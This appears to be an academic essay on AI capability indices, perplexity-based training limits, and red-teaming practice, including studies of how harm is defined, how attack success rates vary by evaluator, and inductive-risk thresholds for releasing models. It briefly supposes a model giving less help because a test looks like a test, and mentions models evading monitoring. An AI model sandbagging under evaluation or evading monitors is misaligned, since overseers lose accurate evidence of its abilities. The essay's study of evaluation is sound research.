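Other researchers start from the results and look for a pattern. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, much as people do on the tests behind Spearman's g. The Epoch Capabilities Index turns this pattern into a single number for each model. According to the summary *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, it uses item response theory, which places models and benchmarks on the same scale and can cope when some models have skipped some tests. In a common form of the theory, a model's expected score is

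1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how steeply scores rise with capability. If a is 1, a model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%, and one that is two units better should score about 88%.

Epoch AI finds that the best models gain about 0.6 units a year on one version of this scale, roughly the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5, and calls a forecast that extends this trend naive. In a separate analysis, it reports that progress on the index sped up by about 90% in April 2024. Progress on the research group METR's benchmark, which measures how long a task models can complete, sped up by 40% that October. In his 2020 paper, Hancox-Li treated agreement between partly independent methods as a sign of truth. By that standard the acceleration looks real, though its size and date remain uncertain.

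None of this shows that models have a single thing called general intelligence. *Unsocial Intelligence* repeats an old objection to factor analysis, the statistical method behind g, which is that many different causes can produce the same correlations. Pupils at rich schools may be better at both swimming and Latin because the schools can afford a pool and a Latin teacher. Similarly, a company with more money can buy more computing power and data and improve its models at everything. But Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also allow g to be used as shorthand for correlated scores, with no claim about causes. Used that way, a general index can predict well as long as the conditions that produced the correlations last.

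### Limiting AI by perplexity

Those conditions are less likely to last if a measure becomes a limit, and OpenAI has proposed just such a limit. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued in November that AI companies should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. The measure applies after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, and before companies train it further to be useful. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities the model gave to each fragment that actually came next, then

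loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

perplexity = e^loss

According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, or a perplexity of about 2.7, which is equivalent to choosing among 2.7 equally likely fragments of text. OpenAI's models began to solve open problems in mathematics at a loss of about 0.76, or a perplexity of 2.1.

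Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes him as saying that he doesn't know what they will be and that "we may not be testing for them today". He wants companies to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross them until they can better understand and monitor their systems. This is a good answer to the argument that a scale for risk must start from particular risks. Specific tests can only find dangers that someone has thought of, and a general measure might give warning of the rest. The warning would be vague, though. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of extinction from AI, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score, according to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz,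 2026).

Perplexity also has technical faults. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more fragments per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per fragment. Each company measures perplexity on its own private code, so their figures aren't comparable.

In December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, raised a more basic objection in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. First, it misses what models gain from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which companies reward good answers. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports his figures in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's own capability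 index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Second, companies could easily make their loss look worse without weakening the model. Third, a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous.

OpenAI's history supports him. Mowshowitz notes that pretraining scores hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while the models improved enormously, although a change in how OpenAI splits text into tokens may have distorted the comparison. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tried to measure the effect in models that anyone can download. At a fixed perplexity, their scores on the Epoch index rose 52% as fast as those of the best such models, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If the same holds for the leading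 companies, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress.

A general measure can be useful for prediction even if we don't know what causes capability. But anyone who wants to use it to control AI has to know the causes, because changing an indicator doesn't necessarily change what it predicts. Perplexity is of some use for control because pretraining is one cause of what models can do. Kaplan would keep it and also track how capable models are once training is finished, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research. He is worried about AI that improves itself without human oversight, and the measures he would use are close to the specific and plural ones in the 2025 paper.

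### What broad models change

Critics of AGI could once point to large gaps in what language models could do. In 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig claimed that the most important parts of AGI already existed, while admitting that models were bad at arithmetic. *Unsocial Intelligence* criticised the pair for not explaining why arithmetic mattered less. That example is now badly outdated. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) observes that models have advanced in reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity as loss has fallen.

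Researchers can measure this kind of breadth by counting the kinds of task a model handles, checking whether it had seen similar ones in training, and testing whether training on one kind helps with another. Such measurements fit the 2025 paper's recommendation that researchers define measurable properties before calling them desirable. The paper's charge of vagueness applies to work that praises generality without defining it, but not to work that measures it.

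The paper's engineering complaint, which comes from Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, has become more serious as models have become more general. Engineers normally test a product under the conditions in which people will use it. A hospital can do that with a program that only reads chest X-rays, but nobody can list all the conditions for a system that its makers sell as able to do almost anything.

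## What follows for red-teaming and claims about dangerous capabilities

Red-teaming is one response to that problem. Red-teamers look for the conditions of use in which a system misbehaves, rather than trying to list every condition. Hancox-Li has done this work himself, and has also managed evaluation datasets and developed tests of whether a system complies with rules. But he doesn't seem to have published his own views on red-teaming or dangerous-capability evaluation.

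The closest evidence of Hancox-Li's views on red-teaming is indirect. In November 2023, his newsletter, *This Week in Responsible AI*, ran an issue titled "This (past two) weeks in Responsible AI". It linked to a policy brief, co-written by Blili-Hamelin, whose title describes red-teaming as "not a one-stop solution to AI harms". Hancox-Li added no comment, and the issue has dozens of other links, so the link is weak evidence of what he thinks. Vijil sells a product that runs red-team tests automatically, drawing on more than 200,000 prompts. Its launch announcement says that human red-team consultants "cannot scale", but it doesn't mention Hancox-Li. His papers on benchmarks still have consequences for red-teaming and for claims about dangerous capabilities.

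### Who decides what counts as harm

Someone has to define harmful behaviour before red-teamers can look for it. Microsoft's red team develops its categories of harm with the company's Office of Responsible AI, following Microsoft's own standard, according to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025). The team only identifies risks, and product teams are responsible for reducing them. Vijil's tests cover profanity, stereotypes, leaks of personal information and much else. A bank might care far more about the leaks than the profanity, but a toy company might not.

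Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024), in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, complain that AI companies rarely explain how they decide what is harmful or why their own staff should be the judges. ("Sociotechnical" means depending on people, institutions and setting as well as technology.) They compare red-teaming with the early days of social media, when moderators worked by the rule "Feel bad? Take it down". Platforms that relied on their own employees often underestimated the abuse that women and minorities faced. The comparison is plausible, but Gillespie and colleagues report no study of red teams and admit that outsiders don't know which harms company testers neglect.

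Companies sometimes bring in outside testers. OpenAI consulted more than 50 experts before it released GPT-4, mostly from cybersecurity and the teams that police online content. Anthropic paid several hundred untrained workers to provoke its chatbot and judge whether its answers were harmful. At a hacking conference in 2023, more than 2,000 volunteers tested leading models, including people who couldn't program. Gillespie and colleagues point out that employees have more technical knowledge than such volunteers but may not be free to refuse a task or speak publicly about what they find.

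The history of red-teaming also affects what testers look for. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), a report that Blili-Hamelin co-wrote for the research institute Data & Society, draws on published work and interviews with practitioners. It traces red-teaming of generative AI partly to military and cybersecurity exercises and partly to technology companies enlisting ordinary users to find faults. Testers from the first tradition imagine an enemy, but some harms occur without one, as when a model produces harsher judgments of speakers of African-American English than of other people.

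*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) gives the best direct evidence of how testers make these choices. It reports interviews with 22 people who had created or reused red-teaming datasets, which are collections of prompts meant to draw out harmful answers. Those who reused a dataset usually adopted its definition of harm and rarely questioned it. One interviewee concentrated on requests for illegal advice because he thought them more serious than fake news about celebrities. Another was building a dataset about social stigmas, and his team kept only the stigmas that seemed reasonable to them and to people living in the United States. A third couldn't decide whether questions about smoking cannabis were harmful, because the law differed between his home country and the country where he worked.

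All 22 interviewees had a background in computer science, and none had worked with experts from other fields on red-teaming, although several thought it would help. One said that only professionals could judge whether a model's answer about poison gas was accurate. Fifteen were doctoral students and only three worked in industry, so the interviews are weak evidence about large companies' red teams. They are better evidence about the public datasets that other researchers then use.

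### What counts as a successful attack

Red-teamers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce a harmful answer. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues reviewed 76 red-teaming papers in *What Counts as Attack Success?* (November 2026) and found that 66 reported this rate. Only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Most of the others borrowed a definition from earlier work or left it to the software that scored the answers.

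Wan and colleagues then tested how much the choice of evaluator affects the results. They collected 2,080 answers from two older Llama models, using two kinds of attack, and scored each answer with eight automatic evaluators from the papers. For the weaker attack, the success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the evaluator and the model. Llama-2 was easier to attack than Llama-3 according to one evaluator (4.4% against 1.9%), but harder according to another (3.5% against 7.7%). One of the researchers labelled all 1,040 answers to the weaker attack by hand and found hardly any difference between the models.

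Some of this disagreement comes from error. One evaluator flagged refusals as harmful because they mentioned bombs, which is a mistake whatever one's values. Other disagreements are about what counts as harm. When a researcher asked for fake news, one model wrote an obviously silly story about pirates, which two evaluators flagged for violence and two others treated as parody. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li would call the first problem epistemic and the second at least partly ethical. Their distinction is useful here because better software can fix the first problem, while the second requires researchers to say what they mean by harm.

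Still, all eight evaluators agreed on 928 of the 1,040 answers, or 89%, and all found the stronger attack far more successful than the weaker. By the standard of Hancox-Li's 2020 paper, the finding about the attacks is solid, but the ranking of the two models isn't. Wan and colleagues recommend reporting results from more than one evaluator. This would let readers see which conclusions depend on the choice of evaluator. Their own labels came from one person and covered only English prompts, so they treat those labels as a reference point rather than the truth.

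Their labelling rule set a lower bar for success for the more serious dangers. For requests about weapons or hacking, an answer that gave steps counted as a success even if the steps wouldn't work. For fake news, the answer also had to be capable of doing harm.

### How much evidence is enough

Philosophers discuss rules of this kind as a matter of inductive risk, the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim. Evidence never makes a scientific claim certain, so anyone who accepts one has decided that the evidence is good enough. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that this decision depends on how bad a mistake would be. A manufacturer needs stronger evidence that a drug contains no poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

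Suppose testers want to know whether a new model could give serious help to someone planning to poison a city's water. Let p be the probability that it could. Let H be the cost of holding the model back if it is in fact safe, and M the cost of clearing it if it is dangerous. Holding it back has an expected cost of (1 − p)H, and clearing it has an expected cost of pM. It is better to hold the model back when

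pM > (1 − p)H, or equivalently p > H/(H + M).

If M is 99 times H, the threshold is 1%. If M is 4 times H, perhaps because hospitals badly need the model, the threshold is 20%. Suppose two evaluators have read the same results and agree that p is 5%. The one who thinks wrongly clearing the model would be 99 times as bad as wrongly holding it back will hold it back, and the one who thinks it would be 4 times as bad will release it. They have no factual disagreement, but more testing might still lead them to the same decision by moving p below 1% or above 20%.

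The calculation leaves out options companies have, such as releasing a model to a few customers or adding safeguards. It also treats H and M as known. But it shows how people can disagree about whether a model is "safe enough" without either side misreading the evidence.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues apply inductive risk to definitions of AGI in their 2024 paper. They argue that because these definitions could have large effects on society, social and political values should influence which ones people accept. They note that a definition may not be a scientific claim in the usual sense. This is a difficulty because inductive risk is about the harm that can come from believing something false, and it isn't clear how a definition could be false, though it can be unhelpful or unfair. The claim that a model can help someone poison a reservoir is either true or false, so the argument suits dangerous-capability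 evaluations better than it suits definitions of AGI.

The formula also suits people with different priorities. If M is human extinction and someone considers it a million times worse than a needless delay, the threshold falls to about one in a million. A person who gives extinction a one-in-a-thousand chance should then hold the model back. The same formula supports caution about a face-recognition system that might cause wrongful arrests, where M is far smaller but p may be far larger. The reasoning does not favour present harms over existential risk. It is hard to use when the threshold is tiny, because no test can distinguish a probability of one in a million from one in ten million, so the decision rests almost entirely on guesses.

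### Could testers simply report the probability?

Richard Jeffrey, another philosopher, objected to Rudner in 1956 that scientists needn't accept or reject claims at all. They can report how probable a claim is and leave the decision to others. One finding may also serve many purposes, and the harm from a mistake differs among them. A 5% chance that a model gives dangerous advice about chemicals might matter much less to a laboratory that uses the model under supervision than to a company that offers it to the public. On Jeffrey's view, the testers should report only the 5% probability.

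Rudner had already considered this argument, and answered that a scientist who reports a probability of 5% has still accepted the claim that the probability is 5%, and must decide whether the evidence for that claim is good enough. Jeffrey's defenders can reply that having a degree of confidence is different from accepting a statement about it, just as someone can be fairly sure it will rain without first deciding how sure they are. This reply seems logically right to many people, and Rudner's answer doesn't settle the dispute.

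But value judgements can enter before anyone calculates a probability. Heather Douglas, whose work on inductive risk the 2024 paper cites, discussed a study of rats exposed to dioxin, a toxic chemical. Pathologists looking at the same liver slides disagreed about which growths were cancerous. A pathologist who fears missing a danger may count the borderline cases, and one who fears a false alarm may not. The evaluators in the attack-success study were similarly divided over the 112 answers. Wan and colleagues also took one evaluator's marks on a scale from 1 to 5 and changed only the mark needed for an attack to count as successful. The success rate was 4.6% when they counted every mark of 3 or above, and 1.3% when they counted only 5s.

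Jeffrey's division of labour would still work if testers published all the borderline cases and let readers decide for themselves how to count them. Wan and colleagues have released their evaluation data. But a company that finds its model giving good advice on making a weapon can't responsibly publish the advice. Outsiders then have to rely on the company's classification, so the division works worst for the most dangerous capabilities.

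### From test results to a risk rating

When a company rates the risk from a model as low, the rating can combine a measurement, an inference and a value judgement. Suppose the company in the water-supply case gives 50 untrained volunteers its model and another 50 only a search engine, and asks both groups to spend an afternoon planning an attack. Experts judge three plans from the first group workable and two from the second. The company then announces that the risk is low.

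The measured part is the count of workable plans. People who think the company's fears are exaggerated and people who think the company is reckless should both accept that count if they trust the experts' marking.

The weakest step is the inference from there to what the model would do for a real attacker. With groups this small, the experiment might easily miss an effect even if the model doubled people's chances of success. A real attacker might also have months to spend, or already know some chemistry. And the model might have given less help because the exercise looked like a test. Larger groups would address the first problem. The others concern external validity, and better experiments could make progress on them whatever anyone's values are.

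Calling the risk "low" can also imply that it is low enough to accept, which is a further judgement. The two evaluators in the water-supply case could agree that 5% is a low probability and still disagree about releasing the model. To decide whether a low risk is acceptable, a company has to weigh the harm the model might do against what people lose if they can't use it, and no experiment with volunteers measures that. Hancox-Li's position implies that a company should state this judgement separately from the evidence, so that a critic can accept the count and dispute the conclusion.

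### Who should set the threshold

A company that sets its own threshold has a reason to set it too high. Suppose society would lose 99 times as much from wrongly clearing a model as from wrongly holding it back, but the company would bear only a tenth of the first loss and all of the second. For the company, M is 9.9 times H, so its threshold is about 9%. If p is 5%, the company releases a model it would have held back if it had counted everyone's losses. Lawsuits and damage to its reputation may narrow this gap, but they won't help much with a disaster that would bankrupt the company.

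If a company disclosed its threshold, outsiders could at least see the problem. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li hold that ethical choices should be made before an evaluation, which suggests that a company should also commit to a threshold before it sees the results, so that it can't choose one it knows its model will pass.

By 2024 Hancox-Li and his co-authors thought openness wasn't enough. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues take their example from Ahmad Elabbar's work on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which summarises climate science for governments. The panel has to choose which findings and figures to include, and 89% of the government reviews of its summary for policymakers come from developed countries. Elabbar argues that explaining those choices openly does little for many of the people they affect. Someone who dislikes the way a report counts emissions would need advanced knowledge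 of carbon accounting to work out an alternative. Similarly, a reader who learns that a red team counted only the 5s as successful attacks may have no idea how the results would look under another rule.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that the people AI is likely to affect, including those who neither build nor fund it, should have a say in its goals. They borrow an argument from Anna Alexandrova and Mark Fabian, who say that researchers studying thick concepts such as well-being shouldn't rely on their own values when the results shape people's lives. According to Alexandrova and Fabian, the values need political legitimacy, which requires a process that includes the people with a stake in the research. The 2024 paper applies this argument to definitions of AGI. The case for applying it to safety thresholds is, if anything, stronger, because a wrong decision could kill people who never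 agreed to take the risk.

The obvious worry is that most people can't judge a test of virology. The paper agrees that expertise is indispensable and rejects holding a referendum on every issue. It points instead to elected representatives and to citizens' assemblies, in which small groups of ordinary people study a question and debate it. In the water-supply case, experts could estimate p while an assembly considered how much worse M is than H. This split won't be perfectly clean, because the experts' own fears may affect how they count borderline cases. An assembly could reduce the problem by telling them in advance which way to lean when they are unsure.

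Secrecy is harder to deal with. Members of an assembly can discuss how much risk of an attack they would tolerate without seeing a recipe for a weapon, but they need to trust whoever tells them that p is 5%. Independent testers with access to the model could check the figure, but the public would still rely on a small group allowed to see the evidence, which is close to the situation the paper criticises.

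Participation is also slow. An assembly may take months, and a company may want to release a model within weeks of finishing it. General thresholds could be ready beforehand, just as building codes exist before anyone designs a particular house. But a new model may have an ability that nobody anticipated, and then someone has to decide quickly. The cautious answer would be a temporary hold until the public process is finished, though what is lost by waiting again depends on H.

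An assembly might still choose badly. Legitimacy concerns who has the right to decide, and people with that right can underestimate or exaggerate a danger. They might also conclude that preventing extinction deserves priority over the harms that Hancox-Li and his co-authors stress, and that decision could be legitimate by the standard of the 2024 paper.
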